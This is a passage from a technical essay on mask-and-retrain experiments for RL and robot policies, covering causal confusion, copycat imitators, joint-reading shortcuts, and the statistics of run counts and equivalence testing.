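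Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining gives the wrong answer because it makes useless inputs look important, but the first model does use those twelve inputs. According to the formula, they contain η, so the model can use them to subtract η from the four informative inputs. It can no longer do this when the twelve are removed. A model refitted without them can still cancel η by combining the four informative inputs with one another, so the twelve are not necessary for training even though the first model uses them.

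The paper acknowledges two limits of ROAR, which also apply to the mirror experiment. The retrained network is not the original network, and when two inputs carry the same information, removing one may not lower accuracy because the network can use the other. To deal with this redundancy, the researchers removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels in turn and looked for sudden drops in accuracy.

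The ROAR results are also a reason to be cautious about heat maps. Three common methods of making them did no better than the random ranking, and only certain ways of combining many maps did clearly better. One of the three was guided backpropagation, which supplies the fine detail in the kind of heat map that drew attention to the rear-view mirror.

### The shape of the mask

A mask's shape can matter as much as its size. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) compared two masks on photographs of 200 bird species. One removed randomly scattered pixels, and the other removed a random rectangle of the same total area. Neither mask depended on a heat map or trained network. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks.

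| Share of the image removed | Scattered pixels | One block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7556 | 0.6586 |
| 30% | 0.7269 | 0.4384 |
| 50% | 0.7099 | 0.2815 |
| 70% | 0.6772 | 0.1705 |
| 90% | 0.6195 | 0.0533 |

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so a network can largely reconstruct a bird from a scattered 10% of the pixels, but a block covering 90% of the picture usually hides most of the bird.

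This affects how ROAR scores heat maps. Song, Cha and Seo blurred the maps before using them to choose which pixels to remove, which makes the removed areas more block-like. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet in 76 of 81 comparisons it lowered accuracy after retraining, which ROAR counts as a better score for the heat map. A different smoothing method did the same in 74 of 81. A high ROAR score may therefore reflect clumped masks rather than a better explanation of the network.

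A test of the mirror would have the same problem. Because the mirror is a solid block, masking it could hurt the policy more than masking the same number of scattered pixels, even if the policy doesn't use the mirror. The control mask should therefore match the mirror's shape as well as its size.

Retraining also makes leaks through a mask's outline more serious. A policy trained on thousands of moving black patches can learn that the patch marks the position of the hidden object, whereas a policy that sees one for the first time may be unable to interpret it.

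### A protocol for policies

A full test has four arms, each with its own set of training runs.

| Arm | What the policy sees in training and testing | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | Everything | Reference |
| Cue masked | Everything except the cue | Measures the loss J(π) − J(π_m) |
| Control region masked | Everything except an irrelevant region of the same size and shape | Measures the effect of covering any such area |
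| Cue only | The cue, with the rest of the image covered | Shows whether the cue is enough to earn a high score |

Everything else should be the same in every arm. For example, *GeoProp* (2026), a study of how robot policies combine camera images with joint positions, trained one version of the policy without joint positions and kept the dataset split, image preprocessing, network, action representation, optimizer and training budget fixed. The rule for choosing which checkpoint to evaluate should also be the same, since picking the best of many checkpoints in one arm and the last checkpoint in another would favour the first arm.

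In imitation learning, every arm can use the same demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, each agent collects its own experience, so every arm should get the same number of environment steps instead. If the researchers tuned settings such as the learning rate on full images, the masked arm may do worse because those settings don't suit it. Tuning every arm with the same effort is the fairest solution, although it takes more compute.

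Each run should start from fresh random weights, so that nothing the network learned from the cue survives. This is impractical for a VLA, whose pretraining is too expensive to repeat. The usual substitute is to start every run from the same pretrained checkpoint, as Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did with π0.5 in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* The result then applies only to fine-tuning. If pretraining has already taught the network to use a cue, a few thousand steps without it may not be enough for the network to find an alternative.

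Researchers often leave out the cue-only arm, but it can be very informative. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) reports a related test on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. A probe without general manipulation ability came within one percentage point of the best published result on three of the benchmark's four parts. A high score on LIBERO is therefore weak evidence of that ability, though a capable policy would also score well.

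A high score in the cue-only arm doesn't prove that the cue is a shortcut. In *Blind Precise Assembly* (2026), policies given only joint readings inserted pegs, meshed gears and threaded nuts with near-perfect success, at least with parts like those in training. The robots searched for the hole by touch, and on peg insertion they took longer than those with cameras. Joint readings are a legitimate basis for these tasks, and a camera policy that did well might or might not depend on those readings.

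### A scoreboard in Sonic the Hedgehog

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) ran both a masked arm and a cue-only arm on Sonic the Hedgehog. The agent earned reward by moving right. It trained on 47 levels and was then tested on 11 unseen levels. Heat maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the top left corner.

The researchers first trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard. It reached a reward of 5,000 on the training levels, the threshold at which they stopped training the ordinary agents. Because the game is deterministic, the agent can use the display to keep its place in a memorized sequence of moves, as with the score in Amidar, but that sequence is useless on a new level.

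They then blacked out only the scoreboard during training. Mean reward on the unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with a larger one. How much of these gains could be due to chance depends on the number of training runs and how much their results varied.

The cue-only arm shows that the scoreboard alone was enough for a high training reward, and the masked arm suggests that seeing it made agents worse at new levels. Neither arm shows directly that the ordinary agents used the scoreboard, although their heat maps make this likely. The training reward would not have revealed the problem, because agents reached the threshold with or without the rest of the picture.

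The masked agents probably still had shortcuts. The heat maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which indicate progress because they move left across the screen as Sonic runs right. Masking the scoreboard removes only one of these cues, so the gain of roughly 10% may understate how much memorizing the levels hurt the agents. The experiment also had no control mask, so it can't rule out that covering any busy corner of the screen would have helped a little.

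### Why a brake light can make a driver worse

In the brake-light example from de Haan and colleagues, the imitator with the dashboard in view drives badly and the one without it drives well. This seems odd, since the first imitator has all the information that the second has and could ignore the light. The paper's term for the failure is causal misidentification, and researchers now usually call it causal confusion. It happens in several steps:

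1. During the demonstrations, the driver sees a pedestrian and brakes, and the light comes on as a result.
2. Braking lasts for many frames. In all of them except the first, the light is already on when the driver chooses to keep braking.
3. The network learns to predict the driver's action from the picture. The light is an easy and nearly perfect predictor, while the pedestrian may be small, partly hidden or different every time.
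4. Held-out demonstrations contain the same pattern, so the error on them is also low.
5. On the road, the light depends on the network's own actions. The car is not braking, so the light is off, and the network therefore doesn't brake. The light never comes on.

This mistake adds little to the training error. Suppose a demonstration has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes once, for 50 frames. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after it ends. It predicts 998 of the 1,000 actions correctly, but it would never start braking when driving on its own, even for a person in the road.

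De Haan and colleagues describe the error in causal terms. Behavioral cloning learns p(Aₜ | Xₜ), the probability of the expert's action given what is in the picture at time t. A policy whose actions affect what it sees next needs p(Aₜ | do(Xₜ)), the probability of that action if someone set the contents of the picture from outside. The two probabilities differ for the light because both the light and the current action depend on what happened a moment earlier. A passenger switching the light on by hand would not make the expert brake. The probabilities agree for the pedestrian because the pedestrian causes the expert to brake.

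The researchers tested this by adding the expert's previous action to tasks that didn't need it. Besides Pong, they used two other Atari games and two simpler control tasks, driving a weak car up a hill and making a one-legged robot hop. In the control tasks, the previous action was an extra number, which they replaced with random noise for the comparison imitators. Every imitator had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. Those without the previous action approached the expert's reward with more demonstrations, while those with it needed many more to do so or never did.

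Adding a cue has an advantage over masking an existing one, because the researchers know that the original observation was enough for the task. The noise is a good control, since it keeps the number of inputs the same. The Atari comparison was slightly less controlled because its other arm had no symbol. A random symbol would have separated the effect of the information from the effect of an extra mark on the screen.

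The driving results that they reproduce from Wang and colleagues show the same pattern in a more realistic setting. The policy without the car's past positions had fewer collisions, drove almost twice as far (268.95 against 144.92) and needed fewer interventions (1.30 against 2.94). The results varied a lot, with spreads of 0.78 and 1.79 around the two intervention figures, but the policy with less information did better on all three measures.

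Letting the imitator drive, even on a familiar road, is enough to expose its reliance on the brake light. The Sonic agents learned by acting, so their shortcut had to work even after their own mistakes. Their reliance on the scoreboard therefore caused no trouble on the training levels, and exposing it required new levels.

### Copying the previous action

Covering the brake light doesn't help if the policy can infer from other input whether the car was braking. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes how a policy that receives several recent frames can do this: two consecutive frames show how the car's motion is changing, which reveals the previous action. Drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing, so the policy can achieve a low error by repeating that action. In the paper's example, a policy that only repeats the previous action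 predicts all but one of the expert's actions correctly, but would never start accelerating by itself.

The paper proposes two conditions for this "copycat" behaviour. The expert's actions must be strongly correlated over time, and past actions must be easy for the policy to recover from its observations. Both conditions are common in driving and robotics. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) adds that a copycat car may brake late rather than fail to brake, which is harder to notice in a short test.

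Researchers have called this problem "copycat", "inertia" and "causal confusion", according to *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021). The paper lists six earlier studies in which imitators with a history of frames did worse than imitators with one frame. It also points out that a policy can be a copycat even when history improves its score, because the benefit of knowing how things are moving may outweigh the harm from the shortcut.

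For the same reason, comparing one frame with several is an imperfect mask-and-retrain test. The single-frame policy loses the speed of every other car as well as the previous action. Zhao, Chen and colleagues use a control for the joint positions of a robot. One policy receives a true history, and another receives the current reading repeated the same number of times. Both have the same number of inputs, so any difference comes from the content of the history. A third arm would still be necessary to separate useful motion from the copied action.

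*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) studies this problem in systems that plan a car's path. *BPP* (2026) examines whether spurious correlations are still a main obstacle for newer kinds of robot policy, including those that choose a sequence of actions at once. Such a policy makes fewer separate decisions, so it has fewer chances to copy its previous actions, but it must still decide when to change what it is doing.

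### Robot silhouettes and guide cones

A mask may hide much less than it seems to. In *SHADOW*, Lepert, Doshi and Bohg (2025) wanted to train a policy on one robot arm and use it on another. As a preliminary test, they replaced the robot in every training and test image with a flat silhouette. In simulation, the success rate went from 0.97 to 0.99 for stacking blocks, stayed at 0.86 for stacking three objects, and went from 0.95 to 0.93 for putting a pod in a coffee machine. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the results on a real robot were similar.

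The researchers conclude correctly that the colours of the robot's own pixels are unimportant for these tasks. This doesn't show that the policy can work without seeing the robot. The program draws the silhouette from the robot's joint angles and geometry, so the shape still shows where the arm is and how far the gripper is from the object.

Another result in the paper suggests that the outline matters a great deal. A policy trained with only the first robot blacked out succeeded in 94% of trials on that robot, but in 2% and 0% on two other arms. When Lepert and colleagues drew the silhouettes of both arms on top of each other in every image, with the grippers in the same place, success rose to 97% on each of the new arms. To test whether the policy needs to see the robot's pose, researchers would have to hide the outline too before retraining.

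In a study of four-legged robots, by contrast, retraining without a cue made the policy worse. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *The Neverwhere Visual Parkour Benchmark Suite*, built more than 60 realistic simulated scenes from scans of two university campuses, where the robots have to cross hurdles, gaps, ramps and stairs. Yellow cones mark the route, and the researchers can add them to the camera images or leave them out. They trained policies with and without cones to imitate a teacher that had extra information about the terrain.

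Policies with cones had higher success rates in both the training scenes and new ones. The paper suggests that the cones provide a pattern that looks the same everywhere and helps the policy focus on its goal. The cones correctly mark where the robot should go, even in new scenes, so they are not a shortcut in the usual sense. But most real staircases have no cones, so the policy with the higher success rate may be less useful outside the simulator.

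The comparison doesn't fully explain why the cones help. They might show the route, or they might make distance easier to judge. A control condition with cones at random places beside the route would help separate these explanations. The researchers also gave some policies the direction of the next waypoint as a number. When they removed it, performance dropped moderately on unseen scenes, though policies could still navigate mainly by what they saw. The number and the cones provide some of the same information, so the effect of removing either one probably understates how much the robot needs to know the route.

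### Withholding joint readings

Most robot policies receive camera images and proprioception, meaning readings of the positions of the robot's joints or gripper. These readings are precise and easy to learn from, so a policy may memorize which movement follows which arm position and make too little use of the images. Several recent studies tested this by training policies again without the readings.

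Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, fine-tuned π0 to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high, then changed the table's height. In another condition, they kept the original kind of policy but shifted its height readings by the same amount as the table. The results table lists the number of successes in 30 trials.

| Table height | With readings | With shifted readings | Without readings | Without readings, wide-angle wrist cameras |
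|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cm (training) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 72 cm | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 90 cm | 0 | 30 | 17 | 29 |

The readings seem to make no difference at the training height, but the policy with readings always failed at the other heights. Shifting the readings to correct one number restored every success, so the failures came from the policy's reliance on absolute height and not from an unfamiliar view of the table.

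Withholding the readings was not enough by itself to make a policy work at other table heights. The policies in the results table output a change in the gripper's position from its current position. Policies trained without readings that instead output changes in joint angles succeeded at 80 cm and failed at every other height. The same change in joint angles moves the gripper differently depending on how the arm is bent, so copying the right joint movement for one height produces the wrong gripper movement at another. The result also depended on the cameras' view. With one ordinary wrist camera, the policy without readings succeeded in only 17 of 30 trials on the higher table.

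Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, found that joint readings can hurt performance even when the table doesn't change. They varied the starting position of the target object and trained policies with five random seeds. Policies with images alone did better on all eight simulated tasks and averaged about 73% success, against 63% for policies that also had joint readings. On six tasks with real robots, the image-only policies succeeded in 76 of 120 trials and the policies with joint readings in 52 of 120.

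Their explanation is that the joint readings reduce the training error faster than the images do. Both inputs contribute to one predicted action, and the remaining error determines how strongly training adjusts the vision part of the network. Once the readings have removed most of the error, the vision part learns little. This is most harmful when the robot changes from one movement to another, because it then has to find the object, and the joint readings contain no information about where it is.

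To check this, Lu and colleagues let an image-only policy perform an assembly task, but for ten steps replaced its actions with those of the policy that also had readings. The swap made little difference while the arm was moving steadily, but it noticeably lowered success when the arm had to locate the base or fit the parts together. This is better evidence about the policy with readings than its overall score, because it shows when that policy's decisions become worse.

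The readings were still useful, but the ordinary training procedure had made poor use of them. When the researchers weakened the training signal to the part of the network that processes the readings, particularly around changes of movement, policies with readings did better than image-only policies on all eight simulated tasks.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues found a small benefit without any such correction. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 45 kitchen tasks and compared a policy without readings with five policies that received them in different ways. The policy without readings succeeded in 54.6% of trials, and the others in 55.7% to 57.7%. Only the best of the five was clearly better, with a gain of 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points (95% interval). That interval accounts for the choice of tasks and trials but not for differences between training runs.

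These results don't necessarily conflict. The kitchen tasks have varied scenes and starting positions, so a memorized arm position is a less reliable guide than it is at a single table. The readings in that study also included the location of the robot's mobile base, which gives useful information about the room as well as the arm. In the pen experiment, training used only one table height, so absolute height was a perfect guide until the researchers moved the table.

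The comparisons of overall success don't show how much a policy with joint readings uses its cameras. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training π0.5 with and without the readings, then blacking out one camera at test time. With both cameras working, the two versions succeeded in 95.3% and 94.7% of episodes, so the readings appeared unnecessary. With the wrist camera black from the start, success fell to 21.3% with readings and to 0% without them.

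The policy with joint readings evidently depended heavily on its wrist camera, unless the black image itself caused most of the failures. But the readings also partly replaced the missing view, an effect that did not show when the cameras worked. The readings made a larger difference on a real robot when the other camera, which views the whole scene, was blacked out. The robot then put a block in a bowl in nine of ten trials with the readings and in none without them.

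## Counting runs and reading a null result

Policies trained with and without a cue often get similar scores, as the racing agents did with and without the mirror. This can mean that the cue makes no difference to training, that there were too few training runs to detect a difference, or that the scores were too close to the maximum or minimum to show one.

### The training run as the unit

Training the same algorithm twice with different random seeds produces two different policies. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated two-legged runner ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. A t-test comparing the groups' learning curves gave p = 0.0016. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two groups of five runs of the same algorithm and got p = 0.031. They then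 measured how often such false differences appear by repeatedly drawing two groups from 42 runs of one algorithm. With five runs per group, a bootstrap test found a false difference about 10% of the time, and Welch's t-test did so slightly more often than the intended 5%.

Driving more laps doesn't solve the problem, because all the laps from one policy share its quirks. Let σ² be the variance between runs and v the variance between laps by the same policy. If each of n runs contributes m laps, the variance of the overall average is

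(σ² + v/m) / n.

Driving more laps per run reduces only v/m, the part of the variance that comes from differences between laps within a run. Suppose that 94% of laps beat the human record, and that this share varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Treating 500 laps from five runs as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 points. The correct standard error is about 2.5 points, and it would still be 2.2 points if every policy drove an unlimited number of laps.

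Knopov and Shvai (2026) use the same decomposition for classifiers in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, with test images in place of laps. In one set of their simulations, the variation between runs was large, and 95% intervals calculated without it contained the true difference only about 53% of the time. Adding runs did not improve that rate.

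The unit to count depends on the claim. Test-time masking tests one particular policy, so episodes can be the unit. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a robot benchmark, ten episodes of a task determine a success rate near 50% only to within about 30 percentage points, and 100 episodes to within about 10. Episodes must be independent. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a robot does a series of jobs without a reset, so each job starts from the state the last one left and the whole series counts as one observation. For claims about unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends counting objects instead of attempts. Mask-and-retrain tests a training procedure, so it needs several training runs in each condition.

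### Evaluating only the best policy

A training run produces many policies as the network changes, and researchers often evaluate only the best one. Vasco and colleagues, for example, evaluated the fastest policy from each run. This is reasonable if researchers would choose a policy for use in the same way, but it discards information about how reliably training produces good policies.

Suppose each run saves ten policies. With the full image, their scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and with the cue masked, they average 92 with a standard deviation of 10. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the best of ten will average about 107.7 with the full image and 107.4 with the mask. The best policies look equally good, although the typical masked policy is 8 points worse. Plotting the scores of all the saved policies would show that difference.

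If researchers choose the best policy by its score and then report that score, it is also too high, because it was probably due partly to luck. Testing the chosen policy on new episodes corrects this. Knopov and Shvai treat the selection rule as part of the training run, so their conclusions apply to training followed by selection under that rule.

Choosing the best runs is worse than choosing the best policy within each run. Henderson and colleagues criticise papers that report only the top few of several runs. If masking the cue caused one run in three to fail, leaving out the failed runs would remove the effect the experiment was meant to detect.

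### Scores with no room to fall

At Spa, every lap by the original racing agents beat the best human time. If masking the mirror had slowed them by half their lead, their lap times would have shown the loss, but the share of record-beating laps would still have been 100%. The Sonic agents' training reward had a similar limit, because the researchers stopped training when it reached 5,000. The number of steps each agent needed to reach that reward would have been more informative than its final training reward.

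Clémente, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *LA-JEPA*, replaced the visual features in a robot policy with features from a video-compression network. The success rate fell by 1.4 points from 97.9% on LIBERO, and by 10.7 points from 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus, which disturbs the scenes. The failure rate rose by two thirds on LIBERO, from 2.1% to 3.5%, and by about half on LIBERO-Plus. When success is close to 100%, a small drop in points can be a large relative increase in failures, so it is better to compare failure rates or use a harder test.

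A perfect score from a few trials is weak evidence too. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) calculates that ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, using a 95% interval. By the same formula, 30 successes in 30 trials are compatible with a rate as low as 89%. The pen-placing policies with and without joint readings both scored 30 out of 30 at the training height, but their performance differed completely when the table moved.

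Graded scores, such as how much of the task the robot completed, can take more values than success or failure. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a difference between policies that took 80 success-or-failure trials to establish but only 18 trials with a continuous score. Using a graded score can therefore reduce the number of test episodes needed, but not the number of separate training runs.

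### How certain is the Sonic gain?

When Song and colleagues blacked out Sonic's scoreboard during training, mean reward on unseen levels rose by 89 with the smaller network. They give the standard deviation between runs as 40 but do not state the number of runs. With five runs per arm, the standard error of the difference would be

√(40²/5 + 40²/5) ≈ 25.

With eight degrees of freedom, the t-distribution multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.31, so the interval is 89 ± 58, or about 31 to 147. The gain would then be unlikely to be due to chance, but its size would be very uncertain.

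The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of runs. The last column gives the largest observed difference that would still support a different claim, that masking changes the reward by less than 50 in either direction.

| Runs per arm | Standard error | 95% interval for the gain of 89 | Largest difference that supports "less than 50" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 | −2 to 180 | None |
| 5 | 25 | 31 to 147 | 3 |
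| 12 | 16 | 55 to 123 | 22 |
| 20 | 13 | 63 to 115 | 29 |

With only three runs per arm, the interval would just include zero. The larger network's gain of 120 would still have an interval above zero, from 29 to 211. The evidence that masking helped is therefore fairly good unless there were only one or two runs.

These intervals cover variation between training runs on the same 11 test levels. Masking might help more on some levels than on others, so finding out whether the gain would hold on a different set would require testing on more levels, not just adding runs.

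### Showing that a difference is small

If the Sonic researchers had instead found almost no change, a p-value above 0.05 would not have been enough to conclude that the scoreboard didn't matter. With five runs per arm and a standard deviation of 40, an ordinary t-test would miss a true change of 50 about six times in ten.

Colas and colleagues compared two versions of a learning algorithm with five runs each and got a null result (p = 0.1). They estimated that a test with five runs each had a 51% chance of missing a difference as large as the one they observed. With ten runs each, the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0037).

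Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim of no difference. The researcher first chooses a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), checks separately whether the data rule out a difference of −δ or lower and a difference of +δ or higher. If both are ruled out at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the true difference lies between −δ and +δ. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that range. The interval is 90% because each test leaves out 5% on one side.

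Knopov and Shvai give a formula for the number of runs per arm:

n ≥ 2σ²(z₀.₉₅ + z₀.₉₀)² / δ².

Here σ is the standard deviation of the run scores, and the z values are 1.645 and 1.282. The formula gives the number of runs per arm needed for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence if the true difference is zero. With σ = 40 and δ = 50, the result is 10.96, which rounds up to 11. Having to estimate σ from the same runs raises this to 12.

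With five runs per arm, the 90% interval extends 47 on either side of the observed difference. The interval would fit within ±50 only if the observed difference were within 3 of zero. Even if masking had no effect, the chance of this is probably between 9% and 17%, so the experiment would very likely be inconclusive.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on the assumptions. If the true difference is 20 instead of zero, each arm needs about 23 runs. If the true difference is zero but the margin is halved to 25, the requirement quadruples to 44. A researcher who only wants to rule out a loss of 50 or more, and doesn't mind a gain, needs only one of the two tests and about nine runs. Ordinary tests also need more runs when the effect is small. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that at its measured variation, detecting a gain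 of 5 percentage points takes 16 runs per arm and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 99.

The same arithmetic applies to the mirror test, which had five runs per arm. Even an observed difference of exactly zero would leave a 90% interval of about ±1.2 times the standard deviation between runs. A loss would have to be about two standard deviations for an ordinary significance test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiment could therefore have missed a loss larger than the typical difference between two runs of the same procedure.

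One successful run is enough to prove that super-human driving is possible without the mirror. It is harder to show that training without the mirror reliably produces such agents, because even if all five runs succeeded, the 95% interval for the success rate of training would extend down to 57%.

### Planning and reporting the comparison

A researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards it is often possible to find one that gives the desired answer. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language-model designs. With a margin of 0.02 in the training loss measure, five pairs counted as equivalent, and with 0.03 all ten did. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that its data would support, but treats it only as a bound on the effect, not as proof of equivalence. For the mirror, a sensible margin would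 be the loss in lap time that would justify fitting a rear-facing camera.

Planning also requires an estimate of the variation between runs, and a small pilot estimates it poorly. Colas and colleagues found that estimates from five runs tend to be too low. In one of their examples, a plausible underestimate would lead researchers to plan seven runs when they needed 17. They recommend at least 20 runs for the pilot, which few groups training large visual policies could afford. Knopov and Shvai suggest using the upper end of a confidence interval for the pilot's variance. In their case study, which had two runs per method, the best estimate of the number of runs needed was 12, but the 95% interval was 4 to 3,542.

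Matching the seeds across arms can save runs. The researcher starts a full-image run and a masked run from the same weights, then analyses the difference within each pair. If the paired scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average difference is multiplied by 1 − ρ. But five pairs leave four degrees of freedom, compared with eight for two unpaired groups of five, which widens the interval. Pairing therefore narrows the interval only when ρ is above about 0.3. In reinforcement learning, runs that start from the same weights soon collect different experience, so the correlation may be lower than that.

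An interval is better than a p-value alone because it shows which losses remain possible. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that inconclusive differences "do not establish equivalence". It also summarises *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021), which recommends confidence intervals, plots of how many runs exceed each score, and the interquartile mean. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the scores, so one extreme run has little influence. This can be a drawback in a masking test, because an occasional failed run may be the main harm from losing the cue. Publishing every score as well is easy with only five or ten runs.

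Robotics studies often use too few runs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* quotes a warning that the results in many robotics papers may be noise, because the experiments are too small to detect real differences reliably. The Colosseum, a benchmark it reviews, evaluated methods on hundreds of test sets but trained each method with only one seed.

Testing many cues also makes a false positive more likely. If none of ten cues matters and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to matter. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of cues, which keeps that chance at or below 5%, but detecting a real effect then takes more runs.

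### A memory study that leaves a result unresolved

*Perception into Imagination* (Li, Tian and colleagues, November 2026) follows most of this advice. Its agents search mazes for targets and record where they have seen them. Each agent trains on the predictions of a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions. The study compares ways of using the remembered positions during these predictions. Within each training run, the designs start from the same weights, and the researchers test them on the same 48 mazes. They fixed the training budgets and main comparisons beforehand, and calculated intervals with training runs as the unit.

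In one maze environment, they also gave the reward-predicting part of the network direct access to the memory, and measured its predictions as well as return. Return rose by 1.00, with a 95% interval of −0.04 to 2.03 over twelve paired runs, which they describe as unresolved. But the network's tendency to predict a reward on reaching a remembered, out-of-view target rose from 0.447 to 0.787, increasing in all twelve runs. Return alone would have shown little of this change. In a mirror test, measuring braking points and steering could reveal changes that return misses.

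In another experiment, Li and colleagues masked the remembered target position in trained agents. One design updated this position as the agent moved through the predicted future, and the other held it fixed. Masking lowered return by an average of 3.54 in the first design and 1.72 in the second. The difference of 1.82 had a 95% interval of −0.65 to 4.29 over six training runs, and they again called it unresolved. The interval includes zero, but it also includes differences larger than the first design's average loss, so the result does not show that the two designs depend equally on the memory.

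In the first design, the loss from masking was between 3.1 and 4.5 in five of the six runs, but only 0.19 in the other. A researcher who had trained only that agent would have concluded that the design hardly used its memory.

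## Varying the layout to see whether the reliance is an artifact

According to Vasco and colleagues, the racing agent attended to its mirror because the track never changed. To test this explanation, researchers have to vary the layout and measure whether policies still rely on the cue.

### How a fixed layout turns scenery into a cue

On a fixed circuit, the car's position determines which bend comes next, and each position always has the same scenery. If the car drives every lap in much the same way, the time since the start of the lap also gives its position. A policy could then use position, time or scenery to predict the next bend. One policy might brake 31 seconds into the lap, another when it reaches a certain tree, and a third when the road ahead curves. All three brake at the same place, but on a new circuit only the third would still brake correctly.

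Some training practices break one of these links but leave the others intact. The racing agent's episodes began at random points on the track, so elapsed time was a poor predictor of position, but the trees stayed in the same places and could still predict it.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, showed how little an agent may learn when nothing varies. They introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with program-generated levels. In one experiment, agents always played the levels in the same order, starting from the first, and became competent at the first several levels of most games. When the researchers then chose the levels at random, the agents' scores showed they had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

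### Invariant and layout-specific features

Song and colleagues, who blacked out Sonic's scoreboard, also give a mathematical model of the problem. In layout θ, the agent observes

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)),

where s is the underlying state, such as the car's position and speed. The features f(s) have the same meaning in every layout, like the road edges ahead. The features g_θ(s) have a meaning that depends on the layout, like the trees, and h combines the two into one image.

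The researchers analyse this model for a linear control problem, in which the best action is a linear function of the state, a = Ps. The policy doesn't receive s itself. It receives two lists of numbers, W_c s and W_θ s, which play the roles of f and g. The first is as long as s, and the second is much longer. The matrix W_c is the same in every level, while W_θ is drawn at random for each one. Neither loses any information about the state, because W_cᵀW_c = I and W_θᵀW_θ = I. Now let a policy put weight α on the first list and 1 − α on the second:

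a = αPW_cᵀ(W_c s) + (1 − α)PW_θᵀ(W_θ s) = αPs + (1 − α)Ps = Ps.

The α cancels, so on a single level every value of α gives the best action and the same training loss. On a different level θ′, the second term becomes (1 − α)PW_θᵀW_θ′s. The product W_θᵀW_θ′ is generally not the identity and averages to zero over all possible levels. The only policy that is optimal across all levels therefore has α = 1, which puts no weight on the layout-specific features.

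Training on a handful of levels is not enough to force α to 1, because the scenery can have many more dimensions than the state, so a policy can hold separate weights for each level's scenery. If the sceneries of the m training levels are orthogonal (W_iᵀW_j = 0 for i ≠ j), a policy with weight α on the invariant features and 1 − α on each level's own scenery is optimal on all m levels whatever the value of α, so the training algorithm determines α.

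Song and colleagues solve a one-step version of this problem for gradient descent. Suppose all the weights start at zero. Errors on every level adjust the weight on the invariant features, but only errors on level i adjust the weight on level i's scenery. The first weight therefore grows m times as large as each of the others, and training ends when the two that apply on any one level add up to 1:

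weight on f = m/(m + 1), weight on each level's g = 1/(m + 1).

With one level, half of the action comes from the scenery, as in the earlier example with two identical inputs. The share falls to a tenth with nine levels and a hundredth with 99. If the right action has a variance of 1, hiding the scenery causes a squared error of 0.25 with one level, 0.01 with nine and 0.0001 with 99. In this model, reliance on scenery therefore shrinks steadily as layouts are added.

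Neural networks start from random weights, which adds a second problem. Gradient descent changes the weights only along directions in which the training observations vary and leaves the rest unchanged. These leftover weights don't affect the policy's behavior in the training levels, but they make it respond unpredictably to new scenery. In the paper's default example, with ten training levels, they add about 50 to the expected cost on a new level, while the learned reliance on scenery adds about 0.05. Smaller starting weights would reduce the leftover part, but the calculation shows that a policy can fail in a new layout even if it hardly used the scenery in the old one.

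The number of layouts needed also depends on the network. In another experiment, Song and colleagues showed convolutional networks only the layout-specific half of the image, so the networks could succeed only by memorizing each level. On the linear control problem, a simple network memorized 30 levels but not 50. A network with residual connections memorized two but not five, and a larger version of it could not memorize even two.

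### A test with four arms

To find out whether a fixed layout causes the reliance, researchers can train four groups of policies: on one layout with the cue visible, on one layout with the cue masked, on many layouts with the cue visible, and on many layouts with the cue masked. They then hide the cue, with no further training, from the two groups that trained with it visible. Let π₁ be a policy trained on one layout and π_M a policy trained on many. Their losses from test-time masking are

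R₁ = J(π₁) − J(π₁∘m) and R_M = J(π_M) − J(π_M∘m).

The reliance is an artifact of the layout if R₁ is clearly above zero and R_M is close to zero.

| R₁ (trained on one layout) | R_M (trained on many layouts) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Near zero | The fixed layout caused the reliance |
| Large | Large | The cue is useful in every layout, or there were too few layouts to make it useless |
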